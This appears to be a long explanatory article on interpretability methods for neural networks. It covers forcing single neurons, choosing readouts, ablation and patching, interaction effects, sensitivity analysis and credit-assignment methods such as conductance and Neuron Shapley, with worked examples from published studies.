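# Forcing a single unit's activation to find out what it does in a neural network

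## Units, concepts and the forcing experiment

A neural network is a long calculation whose settings come from training rather than from a programmer. It computes a very large number of intermediate values between its input (a sentence, a photograph, a random seed) and its output. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what those values do. In one of the field's simplest experiments, a researcher fixes a single intermediate value at a high number, lets the rest of the calculation run as usual, and checks what changes in the output. If trees appear in a generated picture, or a language model starts naming state capitals, the value may stand for trees or for capitals. That conclusion can be wrong in several ways, most of which are hard to spot without knowing exactly what the researcher changed and how they measured the result.

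### Activations, layers and the residual stream

Neural networks compute in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. In an example from Feucht and Bau's *Neuron Interpretation* (2024), a neuron receives the inputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and has weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01. Multiplying each input by its weight and adding the products gives 0.666. The ReLU function then leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so the neuron's activation, its value on this input, is 0.666. A neighbouring neuron receives the same inputs but has weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92, so its sum is about −3.02 and its activation is 0.

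Forcing the neighbouring unit would mean replacing its computed activation of 0 with, say, 2, and then calculating the next layer with the new value. This changes one activation on one run and leaves the weights as they were.

In image networks, a filter slides across the picture and produces a map of numbers, one per position. Some researchers call the filter a neuron, while others call the map a channel and use "neuron" only for a single position in it. The word "unit" covers both. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) use it for any part of a network that has a single number as its value and could have a meaning of its own. That includes neurons, channels, fixed weighted combinations of many neurons ("directions"), and the learned features described later.

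Most language models today are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, at each token's position. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this vector as a running sum. It starts as a representation of the token, and every layer adds the output of an attention block, which moves information between positions, and the output of an MLP block, which works on each position separately. This running sum is called the residual stream. At the end, the model converts it into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

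The residual stream is a sum, so whatever a neuron adds in layer 5 is still there in layer 30 unless something cancels it. A forced neuron can affect the output directly, through its own contribution to the final sum, and indirectly, by changing what later layers compute. Running the rest of the network captures both effects, while translating a vector into vocabulary scores captures only the direct one, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

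### A gated neuron can be high in two directions

In a language model, "neuron" means one entry of an MLP layer after its nonlinear function. Most recent models use a gated design in which each neuron has three weight vectors: g (the gate), u (the linear input) and w (the output). If x is the residual stream at one position, after a rescaling step, then

a = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x)

and the neuron adds a·w to the stream. The product g·x measures how far x points along g, and likewise for u. SiLU, also known as Swish, is the function z/(1 + e^−z). It is close to z when z is large and positive, close to zero when z is large and negative, and dips slightly below zero in between, to about −0.28 at the lowest.

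The vector w is the same for every input, and only its scale varies. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, therefore treat a neuron as a steering vector (a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour) whose strength depends on the context.

If g·x is 3, the gate gives about 2.86. When u·x is 2, the activation is about 5.7 and the neuron adds 5.7 times w. When u·x is −2, the activation is about −5.7 and the neuron subtracts the same amount. A ReLU neuron cannot do this because its activation is never negative. The sign is also only a convention, because flipping the signs of both u and w leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged, as Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*. An instruction to "set the neuron high" is therefore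 incomplete. The neuron has two strong directions, which recent work calls its poles, and a researcher has to try both or find out which one the model uses.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the token "John" on two unrelated kinds of prompt, those about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and those asking who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron does this through negative activations, by adding −w. Forcing it to a large positive value would therefore push the model away from "John".

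The other example comes from *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026), a tool that sorts a neuron's activations by the signs of g·x and u·x. One neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B has an output vector that closely matches the word "again". Based on the weights, Gerstner and Schütze expected its activations to be mostly positive. But 67.7% of them had a positive gate and a negative input, so the neuron was usually subtracting "again", often where the next word was an adverb like "meanwhile" or "instead". The cases that clearly concerned "again" came when both gate and input were negative, about 17% of the time. Forcing this neuron upward would presumably make "again" more likely, a true result that would describe less than a third of its activations.

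SiLU's shallow dip below zero is also useful. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* reports that zeroing only the negative inputs to the nonlinearity in a small set of neurons sharply damaged a model's grammar, while doing the same to many more neurons outside that set left it largely intact.

What counts as "high" depends on the neuron's natural range, the activations it takes on ordinary inputs. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that neurons in one Qwen model have most of their downstream influence above the 97th percentile of those activations and below the 3rd, so it makes sense to look at those two tails first.

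### Concepts, and the instruments that measure them

A concept is a property that the network has learned to represent or produce, such as "tree", "state capital" or "refusal". To study it, a researcher has to turn it into numbers. On the input side, Oikarinen and colleagues treat a concept as a list of labels, one for each input, which may come from an annotated dataset, human raters or another model. They also show that the labels can easily mislead. For example, if a neuron activates on dogs and cats, every image that activates it strongly shows both a pet and an animal, so a researcher cannot tell from those images alone which description is right.

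Forcing a unit's activation high shows its downstream effects, meaning which concepts become stronger or weaker as a result. These changes are measured with a readout, and each common readout misses different effects.

For image generators, the usual readout is a segmentation model, a separate network that labels each pixel of the generated picture as tree, door, sky and so on. Its labels can be used to count tree pixels, for example, but it only recognizes classes on its list, so it might miss a unit's effect on the light or the season. It is also trained on real photographs, which a badly distorted picture may not resemble.

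A probe is a small model trained to predict a concept from a network's activations, such as whether a passage is in German. Probes take little compute, and they work for concepts that never appear in the output. But Sharkey and colleagues stress that probes pick up correlations, and a network need not use everything a probe can find. Probes can also mislead in forcing experiments, because if the forced neuron's w overlaps with the direction the probe measures, the probe's score rises even if no later layer uses the change.

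With language models, most researchers use token probabilities. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) measures a concept by the total probability of the tokens that express it, so refusal is the probability of words like "cannot" and "won't". Others use the difference between two logits, which is convenient but doesn't show which logit moved. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked small models questions whose answer depends on an intermediate name, as when *The Lion King* leads to Simba and then to Scar. Copying the activations of 12 neurons from a simpler question, whose answer is the intermediate name, typically raised that name's logit by 4.1 and lowered the correct answer's by 3.7. Zeroing 12 neurons chosen for that purpose raised the intermediate name's logit by only 2.7 and lowered the correct answer's by 5.4. Both interventions shrink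 the gap between the logits, but copying raises Simba's logit much more, while zeroing mostly lowers Scar's. Token readouts also miss a concept that the model expresses in unlisted words or several sentences later. The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic researchers describe in the Transformer Circuits Thread, addresses the delay by estimating how an activation changes the chance of producing a given token at some later point.

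The remaining option is to use learned features. A sparse autoencoder is a second, wider network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called learned features, from a large dictionary. Its encoder computes f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c), where W, b and c come from training and most entries of f are zero. Its decoder rebuilds x from the directions whose entries are nonzero. Researchers can force a feature, or use features as a readout by checking which ones further along in the network became active. The weakness of this method is that the dictionary is incomplete. Sharkey and colleagues cite a 16-million-feature dictionary for GPT-4. Running the model on the rebuilt activations made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. A dictionary can also lack whole concepts. Dictionaries trained on ordinary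 pretraining text generally lack a good feature for refusing harmful requests, though dictionaries trained on chats have one.

### The procedure, step by step

For example, in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for single neurons in Qwen2.5-7B that give access to facts about one person or place.

1. Choose the unit. They ranked all MLP neurons by how strongly and consistently each activated across varied prompts about the same entity. For Barack Obama the top candidate was neuron 10941 in layer 2.
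2. Choose the forced value. They estimated it from prompts that do name the entity, and tuned the strength for each entity over a small grid. They concede that the tuning may flatter the result.
3. Choose the positions. They replaced the name in each question with a placeholder, as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and forced the neuron at that token only. Yavuz intervened at the last token of the prompt instead. In an image generator the choice is a region of the picture.
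4. Choose the inputs. They kept the 109 questions that the model could already answer when the name was present.
5. Run the network on each input without forcing and again with it, changing nothing else.
6. Subtract the first readout from the second.
7. Average over the inputs. The mean difference in a readout between two forced values of a unit is its average causal effect.
8. Repeat with control units. Here the control was a neuron that the same search had found for a different entity.

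A correct answer was among the model's five most likely next tokens in 63.3% of cases when the right neuron was forced, but in only 1.8% when the wrong neuron or no neuron was forced. That is a large gap against a well-chosen control. Before forcing anything, though, Yona and colleagues had set the placeholder's vector to the average over many entities. The neuron therefore selected Obama from a state that already amounted to "some entity or other", and the experiment does not show that it could produce Obama without that starting state.

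Researchers say they "activated" a neuron when they have done any of three things to its activation a. They may set it to a fixed value (a ← v), which is forcing in the strict sense, add a constant to it (a ← a + c), or multiply it by a constant (a ← αa). Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1 on one prompt and 4 on another. Setting it to 6 gives 6 on both, adding 6 gives 6.1 and 10, and multiplying by 3 gives 0.3 and 12. Multiplying amplifies the existing activation, so it barely changes the value on the first prompt and cannot reveal much about inputs where the neuron is inactive.

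All three are in use. *Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) multiplies the gate's output by 1 + α, which scales the whole activation by the same factor because the activation is a product. *Neural FOXP2* (2026) adds a small amount to one learned feature at a time, because a feature that is active mainly on Hindi text may not make a model write Hindi. The *Neuron Persona Library*, a public website, lists Qwen3-8B's replies to "Who are you?" with each of its 442,368 neurons pushed up and then down. It adds a multiple of w to the residual stream, which is the same as adding to a. The size of the push depends on the typical length of the stream vector, not on the neuron's natural range. At the strongest setting, the added vector is longer than the stream vector.

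Three other methods are closely related to forcing. Ablation sets a unit's activation to zero or to its average value to see what is lost. It tests whether the unit is necessary, while forcing tests whether it is sufficient. Activation patching replaces the unit's activation with its value on another input, for instance by copying it from a prompt about Italy's capital into one about France's. Gradient methods multiply a unit's activation by the slope of the output with respect to that activation. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that this approximates the effect of removing each neuron without a separate run for each.

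Zero is not a fully neutral value. A gated neuron can be active in either the positive or the negative direction, and its usual activation may be far from zero. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) reports that setting the neurons tied to a language to 0 did not have the required effect in Llama-3.1-8B. The value had to be −1 in that model and −2.5 in Mistral-Nemo.

### Why one unit may not deserve the credit

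A polysemantic unit responds to several seemingly unrelated things. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Cammarata, recounts the best-known case, a neuron in an image model that responded to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Normally, other units are active at the same time and can distinguish which of the two is present. A researcher who forces only this neuron doesn't activate those other units, so the result might be cats, cars or a muddle, and it might change with the input.

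Superposition is the leading explanation for polysemantic neurons. The hypothesis is that a network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions, provided that few are active at once, by giving each concept a direction that overlaps slightly with the others. Each concept is then spread over many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many concepts. If that is how a network works, forcing one neuron slightly changes many concepts, and the one that seems to change most may only be the one the readout detects best. A small effect also proves little, because forcing several neurons together can have a larger or smaller effect than the sum of their separate effects (an interaction). The forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that superposition implies polysemantic neurons, but that a network could also have them without superposition, if its concepts had non-overlapping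 directions that did not line up with the neurons.

Researchers disagree about how common the problem is. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main function, and rejects superposition as the explanation for the classic examples. The estimate comes from preliminary audits and depends on the threshold for ignoring weak activations. Tigges and colleagues add that whether a neuron is called "polysemantic" depends on what one counts as a single concept. Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons contribute to the output rather than what activates them, and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, their "John" neuron responds to both password crackers and Gospels, which are unrelated, but contributes the same word for both. This is encouraging for forcing, which tests a neuron's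 effect on the output. However, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model must keep on each token to predict almost as well as before, and found that the largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest. Each neuron may therefore account for a smaller share of the computation in larger models, even if it has only one function.

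To count as real, the change measured in a forcing experiment has to be larger than both numerical noise and the change produced by forcing control units, and it has to reflect the concept rather than a quirk of the readout. Numerical noise can be substantial. In the *Neuron Persona Library* experiments with strong pushes, about a third of replies changed when only the batching of the computation changed.

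Forcing a gated neuron supplies w and bypasses the gate, so it shows what the neuron can push the model towards, but not when, or whether, the model uses it that way in ordinary operation. An intervention can have a real effect and still reveal little about what a unit normally does. Yavuz found 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B whose removal cut the model's margin for the right answer on capital-city questions by 27%, while removing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. But replacing the original 12 neurons' activations with their values from other capital-city questions also did almost nothing. Their activations barely varied between questions, and Yavuz found no evidence that they carried information about which capital was correct.

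## What the measured change is: differences, gradients and interactions

Yavuz's two tests of the same 12 neurons gave different results because each compared a different pair of runs. Every number from a forcing experiment is a difference between two runs, and its meaning depends on both.

### The forced effect and its average

Let a be the unit's activation, r everything else that the later layers receive, and f the readout after the rest of the network has run. On an input x the unit has a natural activation a(x). Forcing it to k changes the readout by

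f(k, r(x)) − f(a(x), r(x))

which is the forced effect on that input. Its starting point varies between inputs, and if the unit is already at k the effect is zero. The average causal effect uses two forced values instead, usually a high one and zero, so that every input contributes the same contrast:

average causal effect = mean over x of [f(k₁, r(x)) − f(k₀, r(x))]

GAN Dissection, a study of image generators, uses an average of this kind.

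The average causal effect of a unit can hide how its effect depends on other units, as two small networks show. Each has units a and b with natural ranges from 0 to 1, and a later unit that computes y from them. In the AND network, y = ReLU(a + b − 1), so y reaches 1 only when both a and b are 1. In the OR network, y = min(1, a + b), so y reaches 1 when either is 1. Suppose b is 1 for half of the inputs and 0 for the rest. In the AND network, forcing a from 0 to 1 raises y by 1 when b is 1 and has no effect when b is 0. In the OR network, it raises y by 1 when b is 0 and has no effect when b is 1. The average causal effect of a is 0.5 in both networks.

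The 0.5 also depends on the inputs. If b is on for only a tenth of them, the averages become 0.1 for AND and 0.9 for OR, even though neither network has changed. An average causal effect therefore describes a unit together with a set of inputs, and it is likely to change if the prompts do.

The measured change also depends on the forced value. With b = 0 in the AND network, forcing a to 1 leaves y at 0, and a has no effect alone anywhere in its natural range. Forcing a to 3 gives y = 2, twice the highest value y reaches in ordinary operation. A researcher who tried only k = 3 would conclude that a produces y without b.

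### When the gradient gives a different answer

The gradient is what remains of the forced effect when the change becomes very small:

∂f/∂a = limit, as ε goes to 0, of [f(a + ε, r) − f(a, r)] / ε

Multiplying this slope by the difference (k − a) gives a first-order estimate of the effect of forcing the neuron. One backward pass through the network computes the slope for every neuron.

The exact forced effect is the slope added up over the whole distance from a to k, so the estimate is only reliable if the slope stays roughly constant along the way. With ReLUs and saturating functions, it often doesn't. In the AND network with a = 0.2 and b = 0.6, the sum a + b − 1 is −0.2, so y and the slope are both 0, and the first-order estimate of the effect is zero for any forced value. But forcing a to 1 raises y to 0.6. In the OR network, the estimate can be too large. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.8, the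 slope is 1, which predicts a rise of 0.9 when a is forced to 1. The actual rise is 0.1, because y is capped at 1.

The gradient measures how the network responds to small changes around its current state, while forcing measures how it responds to a change that may push it past several thresholds. Both measurements are valid, but reporting one as the other is misleading.

Some readouts change only when a threshold is crossed. Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, asked Qwen3-4B to pick an integer from 1 to 30. Adding about 1.82 to one neuron's activation of −9.86 changed the reply from 17 to 15. When they varied this dose in smaller steps, the log-probabilities of the two answers moved gradually, but the reply stayed at 17 up to 87.5% of the dose and was 15 from the full dose onward. If the readout is the number the model writes, the slope is therefore zero almost everywhere,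 and the whole effect occurs in one jump between those two doses. Huang and Liu used gradients only to help nominate candidate neurons and then tested the candidates with finite changes, which seems sensible.

### The second difference

To tell AND from OR, a researcher has to run the network with both units set both ways and compute

f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0)

The second difference is the effect of a when b is on, minus the effect of a when b is off. For AND it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1. For OR it is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. For y = (a + b)/2 it is 0, and the average causal effect of a is again 0.5. The second difference measures the interaction between the two units, and its sign shows whether their joint effect is larger or smaller than the sum of their separate effects.

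Forcing a unit too high doesn't necessarily change the interaction, but it can hide the interaction's importance. If a is forced to 3 instead of 1 in the AND network, the interaction is 3 − 2 − 0 + 0, which is still +1. Within the natural range, the interaction was the entire effect of a. At k = 3, it is only a third of a's effect when b is on.

The interaction also depends on the scale of the readout. Suppose two neurons each add 3 to the log-odds of a concept and do not affect each other. Starting from a probability of about 0.002, either neuron alone raises it to 0.047 and both together raise it to 0.5. The second difference in probability is about +0.41, which looks like an AND gate. Starting from 0.5, one neuron raises the probability to 0.95 and both raise it to 0.998. The second difference is now −0.41, which looks like an OR gate. In log-odds, the second difference is zero in both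 cases. An interaction measured in probabilities may therefore come only from the final conversion of logits into probabilities, so it is worth measuring on both scales. The rescaling of the residual stream between layers can also produce interactions.

### Switching on and switching off find different partners

Units in a network rarely vary independently. Suppose that a and b always switch on together, as two neurons that respond to the same subject might. When both are off, forcing a on does nothing in the AND network and raises y by 1 in the OR network. When both are on, forcing a off lowers y by 1 in the AND network and does nothing in the OR network. A researcher who only forces units on will therefore miss units that combine through an AND, and one who only ablates will miss units that combine through an OR.

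Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that copying clean activations into a corrupted run, which corresponds to switching on, and copying corrupted activations into a clean run, which corresponds to switching off, are not symmetric. Language models contain approximate examples of OR, in which backup heads take over when a researcher ablates certain attention heads. One study they cite found that the backup made up for about 70% of what the ablation removed, leaving only 30% of the original head's effect visible.

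Their invented "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit shows a further complication with forcing a neuron. An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and promotes "Prize". Restoring that neuron's activation alone brings "Prize" back, even though the neuron normally activates only when both words are present, because setting its value skips the upstream AND operation.

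*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the asymmetry to classify the important connections between a model's components. It searches for these connections twice, once by switching off and once by switching on. Connections found only by switching off belong to AND gates, those found only by switching on belong to OR gates, and those found both times belong to what the paper calls ADDER gates, where contributions sum. In the models studied, OR gates typically joined backup routes for one function, while AND gates often joined routes for different functions that were all necessary. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026), which studies what happens to language models' internal circuits during post-training, uses the same classification.

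The rule works only if the two searches are equally strict. If one keeps more connections than the other, the rule mislabels some ADDER connections.

Chen and colleagues also found that gradient-based searches do especially badly here. When such a search switches components off, it finds none of an OR gate's connections. In the small OR network, a + b is 2 when a = b = 1, well past the ceiling, so the slope is zero for both units and the search misses both. A search that actually removes components one after another does a little better. Removing a changes nothing, so the search discards it, but removing b as well changes the output, so the search keeps b.

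### Forcing as a one-at-a-time design

Engineers and environmental scientists used sensitivity analysis on the same problem long before anyone forced neurons. It is the study of how much each input of a mathematical model contributes to the variation in its output. It can be applied to forcing by treating the later layers of the network as the model and the activations in one layer as its inputs. Forcing one neuron while leaving the others in its layer unchanged is then a one-at-a-time design, in which the analyst varies a single input and holds the rest fixed.

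Saltelli and Annoni criticise this design with a geometric argument in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (2010), and Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues repeat it in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (2017). If every input ranges from 0 to 1, the possible combinations fill a cube. The design starts at the centre and moves one input at a time to its lowest and highest values. The points it moves to all lie on the sphere that just fits inside the cube. In three dimensions that sphere fills about half of the cube. In ten dimensions it fills 0.25%, and the design explores even less than that because it only moves along the axes. An MLP layer in a language model has thousands of dimensions.

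With two units that both start off, a one-at-a-time design tests (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1). The AND network outputs 0 at all three points and a nonzero value only at (1,1). Calculating the second difference requires runs at all four points, so this design cannot measure it.

The geometric argument is weaker for neural networks than for climate or chemistry models, for two reasons. First, most corners of the cube are combinations of activations that no ordinary input would produce, so researchers lose little by leaving them unexplored. Second, researchers who average over many prompts start from many points rather than a single centre. They force a neuron on one prompt, return to the natural state, force the next neuron, and later repeat the process on another prompt. *From screening to quantitative sensitivity analysis. A unified approach* calls this a radial design, which starts at a random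 point, takes one step from it for each input, and then begins again from a new point.

Part of the objection still holds, because b changes only when the prompts happen to change it. If b is off in every prompt, a will look useless in the AND network however many prompts there are. Saltelli and colleagues also acknowledge that people like one-at-a-time designs because, when only one input has moved, any change in the output must come from it. Anyone trying to learn what a particular neuron does has a strong reason to want to attribute changes this way.

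### Two remedies: spread and shares of variance

The cheaper remedy keeps the single steps and looks at how much they vary. Morris proposed it in 1991, in *Factorial Sampling Plans for Preliminary Computational Experiments*, and Campolongo, Cariboni and Saltelli (2007), in *An effective screening design for sensitivity analysis of large models*, improved it. The elementary effect of input i at a point X is

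dᵢ(X) = [y(X₁, …, Xᵢ + Δ, …, X_k) − y(X)] / Δ

where k is now the number of inputs. For a neuron, this is the effect of adding Δ to the activation, divided by Δ, and as Δ shrinks it approaches the gradient. Morris computes it at many points and records the mean, μ, and the standard deviation, σ. If σ is large, the input either has a nonlinear effect or interacts with others.

The mean effect, μ, can be zero even when forcing a unit always changes the output. Suppose y is 1 when exactly one of a and b is on, and 0 otherwise. Forcing a on raises y by 1 when b is off and lowers it by 1 when b is on, so μ is zero if b is on half the time. Campolongo and colleagues therefore add μ*, the mean of the absolute effects, which is 1 here. A low μ with a high μ* indicates an effect whose sign depends on the other inputs. Computing μ* takes no extra runs, because it uses the same data as μ.

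Morris's design uses trajectories that each start at a random point and change one input at a time, in random order, without undoing earlier changes. A trajectory therefore takes k + 1 runs and gives one elementary effect for each of the k inputs. Using r trajectories, usually between 10 and 50, takes r(k + 1) runs. For the 442,368 neurons of Qwen3-8B, ten trajectories would take about 4.4 million runs. Every neuron would have changed by the end of a trajectory, leaving the model in a state far from any it normally enters, so the radial version is probably better for networks. Moving neurons in groups, which μ* allows, would reduce the number of runs but wouldn't show which neuron in a group mattered.

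The more expensive remedy divides up the variance of the output. Puy, Becker and colleagues (2020), in *A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis*, give the two indices that analysts use most, named after Sobol':

Sᵢ = V[E(y | xᵢ)] / V(y)

Tᵢ = E[V(y | x₋ᵢ)] / V(y)

Here E is an average, V is a variance, and x₋ᵢ is all the inputs except xᵢ. The first-order index Sᵢ is the share of the variance that xᵢ accounts for by itself. The total-effect index Tᵢ is the share that remains, on average, when all the other inputs are fixed, and it includes every interaction involving xᵢ.

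Estimating T means drawing two random samples of the inputs and changing one input at a time in the first sample to its value in the second. Jansen's formula, one of the most accurate in the comparison by Puy and colleagues, squares the resulting change in y, averages over N pairs of runs, halves the average and divides by V(y). For a neuron, this would amount to the familiar experiment of replacing its activation with its value on another randomly chosen input and averaging the squared change in the readout.

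All of these measures can be calculated by hand for the small networks when a and b are each on half the time, independently of each other.

| Rule for y | Average effect of a | σ of that effect | Second difference | S for a | T for a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| OR | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| (a + b)/2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 if exactly one is on | 0 | 1 | −2 | 0 | 1 |

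Both remedies show that a takes part in an interaction, since σ is above zero and T is larger than S. But AND and OR still differ only in the column for the second difference, because standard deviations and variances discard the interaction's sign. To find out whether the output requires both neurons or just one of them, a researcher has to force them jointly.

According to *A review on global sensitivity analysis methods* (2014), estimating S and T for d inputs takes n(d + 2) runs, where n is the size of the initial sample, and one input's index can need 10,000 runs to reach an uncertainty of 10%. With n = 1,000, the neurons of Qwen3-8B would need about 442 million runs. The decomposition also assumes that the inputs vary independently, but neurons that read the same residual stream don't. Sobol'-style indices have mostly suited small networks. *MS-BACO* (2018), for instance, computed total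 effects for the hidden neurons of a feedforward classifier and added them up over its outputs to measure each neuron's contribution.

### Dividing the credit among hidden units

The effects of changing units one at a time need not add up to the effect of changing them together. Suppose an output is the AND of three units. When all three are off, forcing any one on has no effect. When all three are on, turning any one off removes the whole output, so the three ablation effects add up to three times the output. Some methods avoid this by dividing a fixed total among the units.

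Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, divide the difference between the network's output F on an actual input x and on an uninformative baseline input x′, such as a black image. They move from x′ to x in a straight line and watch each hidden neuron h along the way. Its conductance is

Cond(h) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂h) · (∂h/∂xᵢ) dα

where α is the fraction of the distance covered and the slopes are those at the point reached. At each step, this multiplies the output's slope with respect to the neuron by the neuron's own movement, and then adds up the steps. The conductances of all the neurons in a layer sum to F(x) − F(x′).

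Adding up slopes along a path solves the problem that the ceiling caused for the gradient earlier. If a and b rise together from 0 to 1 in the OR network, each has a slope of 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so each receives a credit of 0.5. But the split depends on the path. If a reaches 1 before b starts to rise, a receives all the credit in the OR network and none in the AND network. The straight line runs between inputs, and the hidden units need not rise together along it. Choosing a different baseline image can therefore change the credit even when the image being explained and its classification stay the same.

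Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on an image classifier. Removing filters in order of conductance, highest first, changed the predicted label after 3.7 filters on average. Removing the top 10 filters by another published score, internal influence, changed the label for only 5 of 100 images. They also compared several scores with the effect of ablating individual filters. The product of gradient and activation correlated best with that effect, at 0.92, compared with 0.79 for conductance. They attribute this to the test, since removing one filter is close to taking a coarse gradient. That is a fair point, but it also means that ablating individual filters can't show which score is right.

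Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, borrow their rule from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a group's reward among its members. Let N be the set of all n units and V(S) the network's performance when only the units in S are working. Unit i receives

φᵢ = (1/n) Σ over S not containing i of [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

where C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of such sets of the same size. Equivalently, switch the units on in a random order, note how much performance rises when i joins, and average over all the orders. This is the only division of the total that gives nothing to units that never matter, gives equal shares to interchangeable units, and adds up correctly when the performance measure is itself a sum. In the AND of three units each receives a third.

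An exact calculation would require testing every subset of the units, so Ghorbani and Zou sample random orders instead. They skip the parts of each order in which the network is too damaged to work, and concentrate on the neurons that might belong in the top group. They computed values for 17,216 filters in the image classifier Inception-v3. Removing the top 10 lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters had no effect.

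Those results show which filters the network's accuracy depends on, but not what any filter contributes or what would happen if one were forced high. The method treats a filter as "off" when its output equals its average. It also averages over networks in which many other filters are off, which is an odd choice for studying how the intact network works. It splits interactions evenly, so two units in an AND get 0.5 each, as do two units in an OR. Conductance and Neuron Shapley assign credit to each unit, which is useful for ranking units but doesn't show how they work together.

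### Capacity, responsiveness and alignment

The rest of the network matters in another way, which doesn't require a particular partner unit. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva split the first-order effect of a push on a concept into three factors. Forcing a neuron from a to k adds v = (k − a)·w to the residual stream. Let J be the table of slopes of every logit with respect to every entry of the stream, so that Jv approximates the change in the logits. Let p be the model's next-token probabilities, and c a list with 1 for each token that expresses the concept and 0 for all the others. Then

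change in the concept's probability ≈ σₚ(Jv) × σₚ(c) × Corrₚ(c, Jv)

where the standard deviations and the correlation weight each token by its probability. Capacity, σₚ(Jv), is how strongly the push moves the logits apart. Responsiveness, σₚ(c), equals √(P(1 − P)) if P is the concept's current total probability, so it is small when the concept is very unlikely or already almost certain. Alignment is the correlation, and it is negative when the push favours other tokens over the concept's own.

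Suppose a push adds 1 to the logits of the concept's tokens and nothing to the others, so alignment is perfect. The formula then reduces to P(1 − P). If P is 0.5, the predicted rise is 0.25 and the actual rise is 0.23. If P is 0.001, the predicted rise is 0.001 and the actual rise is 0.0017. The actual rise is more than a hundred times larger in the first case, although the neuron's effect on the logits is the same in both.

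To test the split, Shafran and Geva took 50 concepts and four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each concept, they found a direction by subtracting the average activation on neutral texts from the average on texts that express the concept. They added these directions to the residual stream on 16,000 passages of web text and compared cases in the top quarter of each factor with cases in the bottom quarter. Low capacity reduced the effect by 84% and low responsiveness by 95%. With low alignment, adding a direction could suppress the concept it was meant to promote.

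One of their examples is the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is". Pushing along a direction for "green" at the last position has the highest capacity, more than three times that of earlier positions, but an alignment of only 0.14. At the word "green", seven positions earlier, the alignment is 0.88, and the first-order effect on the final answer is 3.2 times as large. The choice of position can therefore affect whether a unit appears to influence the answer.

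The direction that most increases a concept also changes with the text. Shafran and Geva computed this direction at each point and found that, in early layers, the directions for the same concept in different passages were nearly perpendicular. A direction taken from another passage kept at most about 40% of the alignment of the locally best one. They studied directions rather than single neurons, but a neuron's output vector w is a fixed direction, so it cannot be well aligned with a concept in every context if the best direction keeps changing.

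As long as the models still wrote fluently, about 94.5% of the probability that a push added went to tokens already among the most likely 2.5%. So if a researcher forces the activation of a neuron for state capitals on prompts where no capital could sensibly come next, the average causal effect, measured in probabilities, will be close to zero whatever the neuron contributes. Reporting the concept's starting probability next to the effect would help readers notice this. Reporting how often the effect was negative would also help, since positive and negative effects cancel in the mean.

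The split is a first-order approximation, so it is most accurate for small changes to the unit's activation. Once forcing the unit moves other units past their thresholds, J changes, and the three factors measured at the start no longer determine the result.

### An interaction measured inside a language model

In Huang and Liu's experiment on numerical choice, one part's contribution changed sign depending on another. After Qwen3-4B had written the first digit, 1, they replaced the outputs of 31 of the 32 attention heads in layer 33 with outputs from a run in which they had partly undone the earlier edit. They measured the log-probability of 7 as the next digit minus that of 5. To test how the replacement's effect depended on the MLP blocks in layers 34 and 35, they either let each block respond to the replacement or clamped it at the output it had without the replacement.

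On one prompt, freeing the layer-34 MLP's output raised the replacement's effect by 0.0106 nat when layer 35 was also free, and lowered it by 0.0118 nat when layer 35 was clamped. A nat is a unit of log-probability, and 0.0106 nat changes the odds by about 1%. The second difference is therefore about 0.0225 nat, larger than either separate effect. Whether the layer-34 MLP supports or opposes the replacement on this prompt depends on whether layer 35 is free or clamped.

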